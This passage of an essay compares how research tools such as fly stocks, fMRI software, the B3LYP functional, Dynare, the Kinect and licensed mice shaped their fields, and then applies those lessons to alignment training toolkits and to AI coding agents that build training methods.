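Wild flies carry hidden genes that kill some offspring or blur the traits, which distorts the counts. Morgan's group therefore inbred its flies into "standard" stocks and exchanged them with other laboratories. In *Lords of the Fly* (1994), Kohler treats these flies as a laboratory instrument that the group built, productive enough to open up many new lines of genetic research.

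Each mapped fruit fly mutant made the next one easier to map, which is the feedback in Arthur's model. Researchers produced tens of thousands of mutants over the decades and kept many as living stocks in milk bottles, according to a Caltech magazine article. Science Musings (1988) attributes the fly's leading position in genetics mostly to its long use, though the fly also had real advantages, including simpler biology than a rat's.

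Flies bred to be uniform are of little use for studying natural variation. In the 1930s Theodosius Dobzhansky, who had worked in Morgan's group, turned to wild populations of another *Drosophila* species. Kohler links this change partly to a quarrel that had cut Dobzhansky off from the group's usual way of working. The existing stocks didn't prevent the change, but it took someone with a reason to stop using them.

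Some of the mutants collected for mapping later helped show how an embryo builds a body, a question on which the standard fly had also seemed to have little to offer. In 1915, Calvin Bridges found a mutant called bithorax, which had part of its body duplicated. Cossins recounts in *Lords of the Fly, circa 1910* that this mutation later helped Edward Lewis discover the Hox genes, which control the layout of the body. Lewis published the main results in 1978. The standard fly doesn't fully explain the 63-year gap, because nobody could clone a gene for most of that time.

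Interpretability researchers have built a similar collection of known circuits in GPT-2 Small. The fly's history suggests that researchers can use such a collection to answer questions its builders never had in mind. Flies were better suited to this, though, because they share many genes with humans through common descent, whereas nobody knows how much of GPT-2 Small's inner workings carries over to current models.

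### False positives in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. A scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, typically about 50,000 according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*. If researchers tested each voxel separately at the usual 5 percent level, about 2,500 would appear active by chance. They therefore look for clusters, which are groups of neighbouring voxels that all pass a threshold such as p = 0.01, and keep only the clusters that are larger than chance would normally produce.

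How large a cluster of voxels must be to count as a real effect depends on how strongly neighbouring voxels resemble one another when there is no effect. The three most common packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, calculated this resemblance from theory, on the assumption that it fades with distance along a bell-shaped curve and at the same rate everywhere in the brain.

In *Cluster failure* (2016), Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested the packages on scans of resting people. They analysed the scans as though the people had been doing a task, so any activity the software linked to the task was a false positive. They ran 3 million group analyses. If the packages had worked as intended, 5 percent would have found at least one false cluster. With a threshold of p = 0.01, the rate was 50 percent or more. With p = 0.001, it was much closer to 5 percent but nearly always above it. Testing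 voxels one by one was, if anything, too cautious.

The similarity between voxels fell with distance more slowly than the bell curve predicted, and it varied across the brain. Permutation tests don't assume a bell curve. To compare two groups of 20 people, the program randomly reassigns people to the groups, records the largest cluster, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. A cluster in the real data counts only if it is larger than 95 percent of those chance clusters. The error rate with this method was close to correct, except in some tests on a single group.

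*Cluster failure* said its results called some 40,000 studies into question, and many headlines followed. Nichols withdrew the number within weeks and published a rough calculation in NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016):

$$40{,}000\times0.80\times0.59\times0.79\times0.24\approx3{,}600$$

The factors are the shares of papers that contained original data, corrected for multiple tests, used clusters to do so, and set a threshold of 0.01 or looser. Nichols rounded the result to 3,500. By the same calculation, about 13,000 papers had made no correction, so skipping the packages' corrections was a bigger problem than the fault in one of them. A false cluster somewhere in the brain doesn't make a study's main finding false. Few studies used the settings that produced the 70 percent false-positive rate, and BrainFacts' *Are fMRI data analysis methods reliable* gives 10 to 20 percent as typical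 for the more common one-group tests.

Nichols's calculation drew on 480 studies, mostly from 2010 and 2011, whose thresholds also depended heavily on the package.

| Package | Studies | 0.01 or looser | 0.005 | 0.001 or stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSL | 68 | 78% | 1% | 21% |
| AFNI | 57 | 32% | 42% | 26% |
| SPM | 298 | 9% | 16% | 74% |

FSL's default threshold at the time was equivalent to about 0.01, and SPM's was 0.001. It is hard to think of a scientific reason for FSL users to want a threshold ten times looser. This is some of the clearest evidence from any field that users keep default settings, and in this case the default greatly affected the error rate.

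SPM's developers, Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston, replied in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that the cluster method fails only with a low threshold, and that this was already well known. Theory did predict the failure, but the table shows that many users either didn't know this or didn't act on it. AFNI's developers added an option that replaces the bell curve with one that falls off more slowly. *Progression from mild cognitive impairment to dementia in Alzheimer's disease* used this option on AFNI's recommendation, though it still reported a secondary analysis at p = 0.01.

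Other critics questioned the test itself. In a commentary also titled *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the results depend heavily on the voxel size to which the software resamples a scan, and that Eklund's team had used the default of 2 millimetres. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) tried more varied task timings and stood by their conclusions.

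Practice did improve. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* found that 95.6 percent of 388 papers from 2017 corrected for multiple tests, compared with 59 percent in an earlier sample from 2007 to 2012. But Friston and colleagues had introduced the cluster method in 1994, so the problem took 22 years to become widely known. Eklund's team had published similar warnings years earlier, and Discover's *Cluster Failure* suggests that it took a famous journal and the alarming number to get people's attention. By then, most laboratories could not repeat their old analyses because they had not archived or shared the data.

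### Gaussian and the B3LYP functional

Chemists often want to know how much energy a reaction releases or what shape a molecule takes. Density functional theory (DFT) calculates such things from the density of electrons around the atoms, at a fraction of the cost of more exact methods. It needs a formula, called a functional, that turns the density into an energy. The exact functional is unknown, so chemists choose among hundreds of approximations. The most popular for many years was B3LYP:

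$$E_{xc}=0.2\,E_x^{\mathrm{HF}}+0.8\,E_x^{\mathrm{LSDA}}+0.72\,\Delta E_x^{\mathrm{B88}}+0.81\,E_c^{\mathrm{LYP}}+0.19\,E_c^{\mathrm{VWN}}$$

The terms marked $x$ are for exchange, an effect of electrons being indistinguishable, and those marked $c$ are for correlation, the tendency of electrons to avoid one another. Axel Becke had published the three mixing weights (0.2, 0.72 and 0.81) in 1993 for use with a different correlation formula, PW91.

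The substitution came from Gaussian, a commercial quantum chemistry program. Johansson (2002), in *Summary*, collected replies to a question on a chemists' mailing list about where B3LYP had come from. Michael Frisch of Gaussian replied that when he first tried Becke's scheme, the program included LYP but not yet PW91, so he used LYP. The fact that Gaussian happened to support LYP and not PW91 thus determined which functional tens of thousands of papers later used.

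The accident did no harm at first. Frisch found that Becke's weights worked well with LYP, and when Gaussian later added PW91, Becke's original combination turned out slightly worse for molecules. B3LYP also met a need. Philip Stephens, who tested it with Frisch, recalled that the older, faster method was too inaccurate for predicting molecular spectra and the accurate one took too much computation. Any chemist using Gaussian could now run B3LYP, a compromise between the two, by typing its name.

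Its formula was ambiguous because Frisch's paper didn't specify which of several published versions of VWN it used, and some other programs implemented a different one. Frisch says the difference changes total energies slightly and predictions hardly at all, so this is a milder case than GRPO, a name shared by several algorithms.

More serious faults emerged as chemists applied B3LYP more widely. It leaves out London dispersion, a weak attraction between all atoms that adds up in large molecules. Paier, Marsman and Kresse (2007) found that B3LYP's errors for the energy needed to break solids into atoms were drastically larger than those of rival functionals. *Extending the reliability and applicability of B3LYP* (2010) called it "by far the most popular density functional in chemistry" and listed five known weaknesses.

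In *A Trip to the Density Functional Theory Zoo* (2019), Goerigk and Mehta ranked 216 variants of functionals on GMTKN55, a benchmark with 1,505 reference values for reactions, barriers and weak attractions. B3LYP came 197th on its own and 72nd with D3, a standard dispersion correction that dates from 2010 and adds almost no computing time. They also saw no move toward more accurate functionals between 2010 and 2017 in an annual online poll of chemists' favourites. In 2017, a third of the most popular functionals were among the 16 worst on the benchmark.

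This fits strict lock-in better than anything in PPO's history. A better option was well documented, many programs offered it, and adding it took a few extra characters. One reason people didn't notice the problem is that two errors partly cancel. Chemists usually ran B3LYP with 6-31G*, a small set of functions for describing electrons, which creates a false attraction between parts of a molecule. This makes up for some of the missing dispersion, so the calculated shapes look reasonable. A chemist who fixed only one of the errors might have got worse results and gone back.

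The evidence has limits. Anyone could vote in the poll, and it recorded what people liked rather than what they ran. Goerigk helped develop several of the recommended alternatives. For a small rigid molecule, the missing dispersion may not matter.

Gaussian can't be the whole explanation either. PBE, which came from physicists, won the poll in five of the eight years, though it ranked only 185th. Old functionals seem to stay popular whichever program introduced them, probably because chemists copy the method section of an earlier paper and reviewers accept it. A contributor to the 2015 mailing-list thread *Constructive DFT suggestions appreciated* recalled the B3LYP/6-31G* days as a time when "all you had was a hammer", but many people were still using B3LYP/6-31G* in 2015, when there were plenty of alternatives.

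### Dynare and models of whole economies

A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model represents an economy as households and firms that plan ahead while random shocks hit them. Planning ahead makes the mathematics awkward, because what people do today depends on what they expect tomorrow. A share price is the simplest example. If $p_t$ is the price, $d_t$ the dividend and $\beta$ the weight people give to next year, then

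$$p_t=d_t+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_t\,p_{t+1}$$

and next year's price depends in turn on the year after. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.95 and people expect each dividend to be 80 percent of the last. The whole chain then adds up to $p_t=d_t/(1-0.95\times0.8)$, or about 4.2 times the dividend. A DSGE model may have dozens of linked equations like this, most of them without such a neat solution.

Dynare is free software that solves economic models. The user types the equations into a text file much as they would appear in a paper. The program translates them into code, finds the state in which the economy would settle without shocks, and approximates its behaviour near that state. *Write Your Model Almost as You Would on Paper* (Cherrier, Saïdi and Sergi, 2023) traces Dynare to a group of French economists around 1990. Jean-Pierre Laffargue had a fast algorithm but had to refer to every variable by number,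 and he sometimes typed X(13) for X(14). Michel Juillard wrote Dynare so that users would not have to number variables. A later user estimated that someone with moderate experience could code a basic model in an hour.

The economists Christopher Carroll and Edmund Crawley wrote in 2017 that the software Dynare was "much of the reason" for the ubiquity of dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. The dates suggest that Dynare played a smaller role. Cherrier and colleagues list DSGE models at central banks and other policy institutions, along with the software mentioned in each model's documentation.

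| Models dating from | Documentation names software | Mentions TROLL | Mentions Dynare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2006 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| 2007–2017 | 18 | 2 | 13 |

Some documents mention both Dynare and TROLL, a commercial program. The International Monetary Fund and the US Federal Reserve built their early models in TROLL. The European Central Bank's 2003 model became the one that others followed. Dynare didn't gain the statistical method that made that model famous until 2004, and Norway's central bank paid for the work. The leading institutions therefore adopted DSGE models first, and Dynare's developers responded to the demand. Dynare probably widened the models' use afterwards. Its later users include the central banks of Peru, Colombia, Iceland and the Philippines, which had fewer specialists to write their own code. Universities could also teach with it at no cost. The list of users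 is incomplete, and it doesn't show how many of these banks would have bought TROLL if Dynare hadn't existed.

Critics complained that Dynare was so convenient that students treated it as a black box and never learned how their models worked. The economist Harald Uhlig praised it for lowering the barrier to entry but warned that poor models would still give poor results.

Dynare's standard models also treated all households as one average household, so they couldn't show how a shock affects rich and poor differently. Economists had long known about this gap, and models with varied households existed by the 1990s, but they were hard to solve. In 2019 Adrien Auclert and colleagues circulated a much faster method, which they published in 2021 with their own code. Bardóczy, Shanker and Velásquez-Giraldo (2026), in *Sequence-Space Jacobians of Life-Cycle Models*, say it fuelled "an explosion of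 applications". Bardóczy helped invent the method, and nobody has counted the applications, but in this case difficulty does seem to have held research back. The obstacle was the lack of a fast algorithm more than the lack of a Dynare command, since the surge began years before Dynare supported such models.

Dynare added that support in version 7.0. According to its release notes, the examples include the same models as the rival package. Version 7.0 had a bad bug that made it read certain constraints, such as a limit on borrowing, with the wrong sign in models with varied households. Dynare's announcement of the next release, version 7.1 (2026), lists the fix.

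### What alignment toolkits have in common with these tools

| Tool | Made cheap | Left out | How the flaw came to light | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncogene package | experiments on cancer genes | slower, more fundamental questions | complaints from senior researchers | no clear correction |
| Standard fly | mapping genes | natural variation, development | researchers asked new questions | about 20 years for variation, 60 for development |
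| fMRI packages | deciding which clusters are real | how brain signals really spread | tests on resting brains | 22 years |
| B3LYP in Gaussian | energies and shapes of molecules | dispersion | comparison with more exact methods | a fix after 16 years, with many users still ignoring it in 2017 |
| Dynare | solving models with one average household | differences between households | known from the start | about five years after the fast method's publication |

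Dynare is the tool most like TRL. Both are free, replace weeks of programming with a short configuration, and implemented methods that leading institutions had already adopted. If the comparison holds, TRL has mainly brought more people into alignment training rather than determined which method they use.

The fMRI packages are the best example of what defaults can do. Both the FSL users who kept a loose default threshold and the people who ran old GRPO recipes with truncated sampling had a source of error that they probably never chose. The use of B3LYP in chemistry is more like the habit of testing new alignment methods on Llama 3 and UltraFeedback, which each paper justifies by citing the previous one.

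Fujimura's package fits alignment less closely. Like that package, RLHF joins an idea, that a model can learn human values from comparisons, to a ready-made procedure. But an alignment researcher can install a different toolkit in an afternoon, while cancer laboratories had to hire staff, buy equipment and win grants before they could change direction, and those commitments tied them to the new line of work.

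Alignment toolkits also change much faster. TRL's developers moved PPO to the experimental tier less than six years after the library's first commit, while chemists were still voting for uncorrected B3LYP 23 years after its introduction. In 2025, critics showed that dividing by answer length biases GRPO, and TRL's developers changed the default the same year. Fast turnover keeps a bad default from lasting for decades, but leaves less time to test each default before it is replaced.

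Anyone can propose a trainer for TRL because its code is open, whereas only Gaussian's owners could add a functional to the official program. But open code does not always expose errors. SPM, FSL and AFNI all made their source code available, yet the error survived for two decades because it lay in an assumption about brains, which nobody could check by reading the code. Eklund's team found it by running the software on data with no real effect. Alignment researchers could do something similar by giving a trainer random rewards. Any consistent change in the model's behaviour would then have to come from the training procedure, since random rewards contain no information about what people prefer.

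## Natural experiments on access to research tools

Nobody knows which functional chemists would have used in the 1990s if Gaussian had supported PW91 from the start. Occasionally, though, an outside event makes a research tool cheap for some projects while leaving similar ones unaffected, and comparing the two groups gives a natural experiment. This is less reliable than handing out tools at random, but it is better evidence of cause and effect than a history or an interview. Two such studies, on a video game controller and on laboratory mice, found that researchers explored more widely once the tool became cheap. A study of genetics data found that early information could instead narrow what researchers explored.

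### A game controller in the laboratory

On 4 November 2010 Microsoft launched the Kinect, a $150 add-on that let people play Xbox games by moving their bodies. It tracked movement in three dimensions, which computer vision researchers had been doing with a lot of custom code and, in some cases, cameras that cost $10,000 to $20,000. Microsoft hadn't designed the Kinect for researchers. The electronics company Adafruit offered a prize for software that would connect it to other devices, and doubled the prize to $2,000 after Microsoft threatened to involve the police. A Spanish student who didn't own an Xbox bought a Kinect on the morning of 11 November and won the prize that day.

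Because the launch was a surprise, Furman and Teodoridis could treat it as a natural experiment in their 2020 paper, *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*. They studied papers in computer science and electrical engineering from 2007 to 2014. They matched insiders, who had published on motion sensing before the launch, and newcomers, who started only afterwards, with researchers outside motion sensing who had similar records before the launch, including output, number of co-authors and range of topics.

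| Papers per person per year | 2007–2010 | 2011–2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 1.068 | 1.676 | +0.608 |
| Their comparison group | 1.086 | 1.022 | −0.064 |
| Insiders | 1.182 | 1.249 | +0.067 |
| Their comparison group | 1.214 | 1.153 | −0.061 |

The newcomers' increase of 0.608 papers a year doesn't isolate the Kinect's effect, because other things also changed in those years. The comparison group, which didn't take up motion sensing, published 0.064 fewer papers a year over the same period. Subtracting that change from the newcomers' increase gives a difference-in-differences estimate of 0.608 − (−0.064), or 0.672 extra papers a year. The estimate for insiders is 0.128.

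A regression does the same job while allowing for differences between people and years:

$$y_{it}=\beta\,(T_i\times A_t)+\delta_i+\gamma_t+\varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the output of researcher $i$ in year $t$. $T_i$ is 1 for researchers in motion sensing and 0 for the rest, and $A_t$ is 1 after the launch and 0 before. The term $\delta_i$ accounts for each person's usual output, $\gamma_t$ accounts for whatever affected everyone that year, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. $\beta$ is then the effect of the Kinect. Using a version of this equation for counts that also adjusted for how long people had been publishing, Furman and Teodoridis estimated that output rose by 9 percent for insiders and 65 percent for newcomers.

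The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the Kinect. Nobody can observe that, but a gap that was already widening before 2010 would have cast doubt on the assumption. Furman and Teodoridis found no such gap, even in the data before matching.

The estimate for newcomers has a more serious problem because researchers qualified as newcomers by what they published after the launch. Suppose the Kinect had no effect and every paper had a 1 percent chance of involving motion sensing. Someone who wrote eight papers after 2010 would be about twice as likely to count as a newcomer as someone who wrote four. The group would over-represent people whose output had risen for other reasons, and matching on earlier output wouldn't prevent this. Leaving out the newcomers' motion-sensing papers lowers the estimate to 36 percent but doesn't remove the bias. The insiders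 qualified before the launch, so the 9 percent estimate for them is more trustworthy.

### How far researchers moved

Furman and Teodoridis also sorted the papers into about 50 topics with a program that groups texts by their vocabulary. The number of topics a person covered in a year, counted paper by paper, rose by 8 percent for insiders and 65 percent for newcomers. To measure how far each person moved between topics, Furman and Teodoridis added up the distances between each of the person's topics in one year and each in the next, then divided by the number of topics in the first year. This measure rose by 7 percent for insiders and 66 percent for newcomers.

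These figures almost match the growth in papers, which may explain most of the increase. If a researcher had two topics last year and three this year, with each old topic 0.9 from each new one, the distances would total 2 × 3 × 0.9 = 5.4, giving a score of 2.7. With six topics this year at the same distance, the score would double to 5.4, although the new topics would be no further from the old ones. The Kinect may therefore have let people do more research of about the same variety, rather than pushing them into new areas.

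Better evidence of a change in direction comes from people publishing in the database for the first time. For four years, about 1 percent of them published a motion-sensing paper in their first year. The share then rose every year, reaching 2.5 percent in 2014. There is no comparison group, but the timing fits.

The price cut and the publicity may also have contributed, and Furman and Teodoridis can't separate their effects from that of the reduced programming work. A trainer reduces programming work but doesn't make GPUs cheaper, so it might have a smaller effect than the Kinect.

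Individual researchers can also study a wider range of topics without making the field more varied. If ten researchers with ten different specialities each add a project on DPO, each covers more topics, but their work overlaps more.

### Opening access to engineered mice

Biologists study diseases in mice with particular genetic changes. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of making such mice, Cre-lox and Onco. Its licence required yearly reports on experiments, restricted sharing between laboratories and gave DuPont a share of revenue from any later product. Making a new mouse from scratch took at least 18 months. The US National Institutes of Health persuaded DuPont to drop these terms for academics, in July 1998 for Cre-lox and a year later for Onco. After that, researchers needed only a one-page form and a small fee, according to the American Economic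 Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

Access to knock-out mice, which lack a chosen gene, didn't change, because the University of Utah had never enforced its patent on them. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) used these mice, along with mice that had natural mutations, as the main comparison in *Of Mice and Academics*. Biologists normally cite the paper that introduced a mouse when they use it, so the team tracked citations to 2,171 of these papers. Only 130 described Cre-lox or Onco mice.

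After allowing time for the agreements to affect publications, Murray and colleagues found that citations to the opened mice were 30 percent higher than expected from the comparison. The increase was 22 percent in the first three years and 43 percent later. They then split the citations by whether the senior author, institution, journal or keyword had already appeared in earlier citations to the same mouse.

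| Effect of the agreements on citations | Already linked to the mouse | New to the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Senior authors | +13.5% | +37.9% |
| Institutions | +12.7% | +26.9% |
| Journals | +20.1% | +38.1% |
| Keywords | −7.5% | +26.0% |

The figures for established authors and old keywords could easily be due to chance, but all four figures for new authors and new keywords are statistically significant. The keywords are better evidence of new research directions than the Kinect study's topic counts, because old keywords would also have become more common if biologists had only done more of the same work.

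The American Economic Association suggests that access costs might narrow research because a laboratory that already has a mouse keeps using it for similar work, while one with an odd idea won't pay a large sum upfront for an experiment that may lead nowhere. An alignment researcher who must program for 30 days before running a speculative experiment faces the same problem.

A stricter analysis weakens the evidence for new directions. Aghion's lecture slides, *Économie de la science* (2016), report results from a model that allows the opened mice to have had a separate trend all along. In this model, citations initially rise by 14.5 percent, which is only marginally significant, and then grow by an extra 5 percent a year. The extra growth is 5.3 percent a year for new keywords and 4.5 percent for old ones, so the contrast between them mostly disappears. With only 130 opened mice, the study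 provides stronger evidence about the amount of research than about its direction.

Researchers switching between mice could also distort the result. If two mice get 100 citations each and ten researchers move from the closed one to the opened one, the counts become 90 and 110. The difference-in-differences estimate is then 20 extra citations, although the total hasn't changed. This probably matters little here, because the researchers who switched would have been spread across nearly 1,900 knock-out mice. It would matter much more if researchers were switching between a few competing alignment methods.

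Opening access to a tool might also discourage people from inventing new ones, but the published version of *Of Mice and Academics* (2016) found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice.

### AlphaFold and LLaMA

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a more recent example. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) estimates AlphaFold's effect on how often structural biologists worked with computer scientists in each year, relative to 2019. The effect wasn't significant in 2020, when few papers could yet have used AlphaFold, and it declined from 2022 to 2024. The study attributes the decline to tutorials and easier versions, which left biologists with less need for a computer scientist's help. Computer scientists may also have become busier with language models in those years. If the study's explanation is right,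 a tool can increase collaboration between two fields while it is hard to use, and that increase can shrink as the tool becomes easier.

The closest case to alignment is the release of Meta's LLaMA in February 2023, which gave researchers a capable language model they could modify. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) compared the GitHub contributions of about 6,400 language model researchers with those of about 4,800 others. Activity among the language model researchers seems to have risen, and the gap between the two groups grew over time. But GPT-4 came out within weeks of LLaMA, and the study makes no strong causal claim. GitHub contributions also don't show which methods people worked on.

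### A promising start that narrowed the search

In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) argue that data on a good project can reduce discovery by stopping people from looking for a better one, mainly because each person would rather let someone else take the risk. The name comes from the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there.

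Suppose method A is worth 6 units a year to a researcher. An untried method B has a one in three chance of being worth 10 a year and is otherwise worth 3. Over two years, a researcher who only uses A gets 12. One who tries B in the first year and then keeps the better method gets 12.7 on average. One who uses A in the first year while a colleague tries B gets 13.3 on average, because she can switch to B if it works. Each researcher therefore does better by trying B than by always using A, but better still by letting a colleague try it first.

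Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the idea in an online experiment. According to an earlier version of *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, showing people the true value of one attractive option lowered their payoffs by up to 17 percent and made them 54 percent less likely to find the best option.

They also looked at research on the genetic causes of disease. Diseases with a promising early target could differ from others in many ways. To account for this, they used the fact that some human genes have counterparts in laboratory mice. Those genes are cheaper to study, so scientists collected data on them first, whether or not they mattered most for a disease. Diseases where the early evidence looked promising were 16 percentage points less likely to produce a breakthrough than those where early efforts had failed. Competition between scientists reduced the effect but didn't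 remove it.

### Tools for many methods and tools for one

Researchers used the Kinect and the mice in many methods. They can analyse a Kinect's recordings of movement however they like, for example. But a trainer carries out one method, so making that method easier to use also makes its rivals harder to use by comparison.

In the earlier example of a researcher choosing between two methods, a trainer cut method A's project to 32 days, while method B's still took 60. A library that instead saved 20 days of programming on either method would cut both projects to 40 days. More people would have time for a project, and they would still choose between A and B on merit.

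The mouse study therefore gives little reason to expect that a new trainer would broaden the range of training methods researchers study. The trainer should bring more people and applications to method A and draw some researchers away from B. Small variations on A should also multiply, because the trainer makes them easier to implement. Variants of DPO did multiply after TRL added its DPO trainer, though DPO's popularity could also explain that. If A is good but not the best, the streetlight effect would make the problem worse, since good results with A give each researcher a reason to leave B to someone else.

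Researchers can also use the same trainer to study something other than training methods. A researcher who wants to know whether preference data from different countries lead a model to refuse different requests has to train several models, but she may not care which algorithm she uses. For her, the DPO trainer is much like a Kinect, a ready-made tool for studying something else. Toolkits could therefore lead people to ask a wider range of questions about trained models while comparing a narrower range of training methods. Counting keywords across all alignment papers might detect only the first effect.

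### Releases that could serve as experiments

Among the better-known training methods, RLOO offers the best test of whether toolkit support affects which methods get studied, because TRL added its RLOO trainer in June 2024, almost four months after Ahmadian and colleagues had drawn attention to the method. The gap was shorter for DPO, and the GRPO trainer came out during the excitement over R1.

Plain REINFORCE with a baseline, which Ahmadian and colleagues tested alongside RLOO, could serve as the comparison. Researchers would count the papers by other groups that ran each method between February 2024 and January 2025, when GRPO took over. They would also need to count papers across all reinforcement learning methods, to distinguish new research from researchers switching methods. But RLOO had beaten REINFORCE in the original tests, so interest in it might have grown faster anyway. A single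 pair of methods can't rule that out, but pooling it with the late additions in Pan's data would help.

TransformerLens 3.0, released in April 2026, is closer to the mouse study. It roughly doubled the number of model designs that interpretability researchers could load with the library. Models that the library already supported would be the control group, as the knock-out mice were. The comparison should match models by age, size and ability, because a model released in 2026 would attract more papers that year with or without TransformerLens. It should also leave out models that researchers could already study easily with NNsight.

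If missing support had held researchers back, papers on the newly supported models should increase relative to papers on the matched models, and many should come from researchers new to those models. If researchers stay with GPT-2 Small because they already know its circuits, the release should make little difference.

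## AI coding agents as users of toolkits

The argument that toolkits steer research depends on the assumption that researchers must spend weeks programming any method the toolkits don't support. AI coding agents, language models that write, run and correct code with little supervision, have made that assumption much weaker. If an agent can produce a working trainer overnight, the methods already in TRL lose most of their advantage. But agents also choose libraries and methods, and if thousands of researchers rely on the same few agents, those choices could narrow the range of methods studied in a new way.

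### The falling cost of writing code

Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, used to consist of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig, far more code than a PPO trainer contains. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes moving all of it to another language, Rust, in 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the peak. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto's reaction that programming languages used to be lock-in and increasingly are not.

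Bun's developers could test the port by running the same million or so checks on both versions, because they had written the tests in a third language. The port still introduced 19 known bugs, mostly where code looked the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently. A newly published training method has no test suite of that size, and a trainer with the wrong padding token still runs and produces a plausible score. Someone therefore has to confirm that the agent's code implements the method.

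In the earlier example, a method without a trainer took 60 days to study and a supported one took 32. If an agent writes the missing code in a day and the researcher spends four days checking it, the 60 days become 35, and the unsupported method only has to be worth about 9 percent more than the supported one. The gap narrows only if agents speed up programming more than the rest of the project. If they made every part ten times faster, the ratio would still be 60 to 32. But some of the work can't speed up that much, because a training run takes just as long whoever wrote the code.

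Agents can also build a whole training pipeline. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a pretrained model, one GPU for ten hours and internet access, but no starter code, data or settings. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 raised a small Gemma model from 0 to 37.3 percent on a programming test, for $4.62 in model fees. The best agent averaged 23.2 percent across all the tests, against 51.1 percent for the versions that companies had trained. Several later systems have improved on that March 2026 result.

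### The code that Anthropic's agents started with

In an experiment at Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, 2026) let nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write their own methods for training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The agents had a small toolkit, with helper functions for training and running models and code for several existing methods. They recovered 97 percent of the performance lost by not having correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning four published methods, the best of which recovered 23 percent. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

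The agents had convenient training code but went well beyond it. One method, which recovered 93 percent, finished training by making random changes to some of the model's weights and moving in the directions that made its answers more consistent. This replaced the gradient calculations that ordinary trainers depend on.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave their agents more freedom. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on each of ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They received a description of the failure, a survey of the literature, and a forum where they could read one another's results and code. The description of the setup doesn't mention a ready-made trainer. Each method was a self-contained program that could use any technique, as long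 as it trained in about 30 minutes on one GPU and didn't use benchmark data or copy a stronger model. An agent using DPO could presumably have imported TRL, and counting the imports in the agents' 1,601 programs would show how often that happened.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the sycophancy experiment with limits on what the agents could change. The table shows the best result from each run, as a share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score.

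| What the agents could use | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public datasets | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a KL term tying the model to a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Any technique | 26.4% |

The best unrestricted method for reducing sycophancy edited a copy of the model's activations, then trained the model to imitate that copy. Agents confined to an ordinary supervised trainer would have achieved less than a quarter of the improvement. With only one run per condition, the small differences mean little, but this large one suggests that agents benefit from being able to write their own training code. For deception, however, the best method used the ordinary supervised loss and got its results from carefully paired examples, so a standard trainer could have run it.

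Compute still restricted the agents. They rarely tried reinforcement learning, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the 30-minute limit. In a later test on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers let the agent create only training data, not new methods, to keep each attempt cheap and fast. As code gets easier to produce, limits like these may do more than missing trainers to keep methods from being studied.

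### Agents that converge on the same method

Despite their freedom, the agents working on each failure mostly settled on a single kind of method. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. Anthropic says the agents converged on methods that the research literature favours. They could therefore have reproduced the field's existing preferences even without a toolkit.

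Chen and colleagues measured variety with Shannon entropy. If a share $p_i$ of the methods belongs to family $i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

The entropy of a set of methods is 3 bits if they are split evenly among eight families and 0 if they all belong to one. In an experiment on jailbreaks, some teams of five agents started from five different human ideas, while others started from one shared idea. Entropy began at 1.9 bits for the first group and 1.5 for the second, but the difference vanished within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy when ten of the last eleven methods belong to one family.

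Some of this convergence is just good searching, since the agents could see which methods scored well and refining the best one is often sensible. They could still change methods, and on two failures they switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation once it performed better. It is unclear whether more variety would have helped. Wen and colleagues found that assigning each agent a different direction led to faster progress and a better final result, while Chen and colleagues found no benefit from different starting ideas.

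Human ideas may be no more original than the agents'. When language models rated novelty on a scale of 1 to 100, the agents' winning methods scored 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, and the human ideas scored 36 and 41. Agents can search more widely if someone tells them to. When Chen and colleagues had a model reject every proposal it rated too predictable, the new winning methods scored 64 and 66 for novelty and did at least as well on the benchmarks as the old ones. But the benefit varied in simulated conversations, where the new power-seeking method was much safer than the old one and the new sycophancy method was worse.

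### Which libraries language models choose

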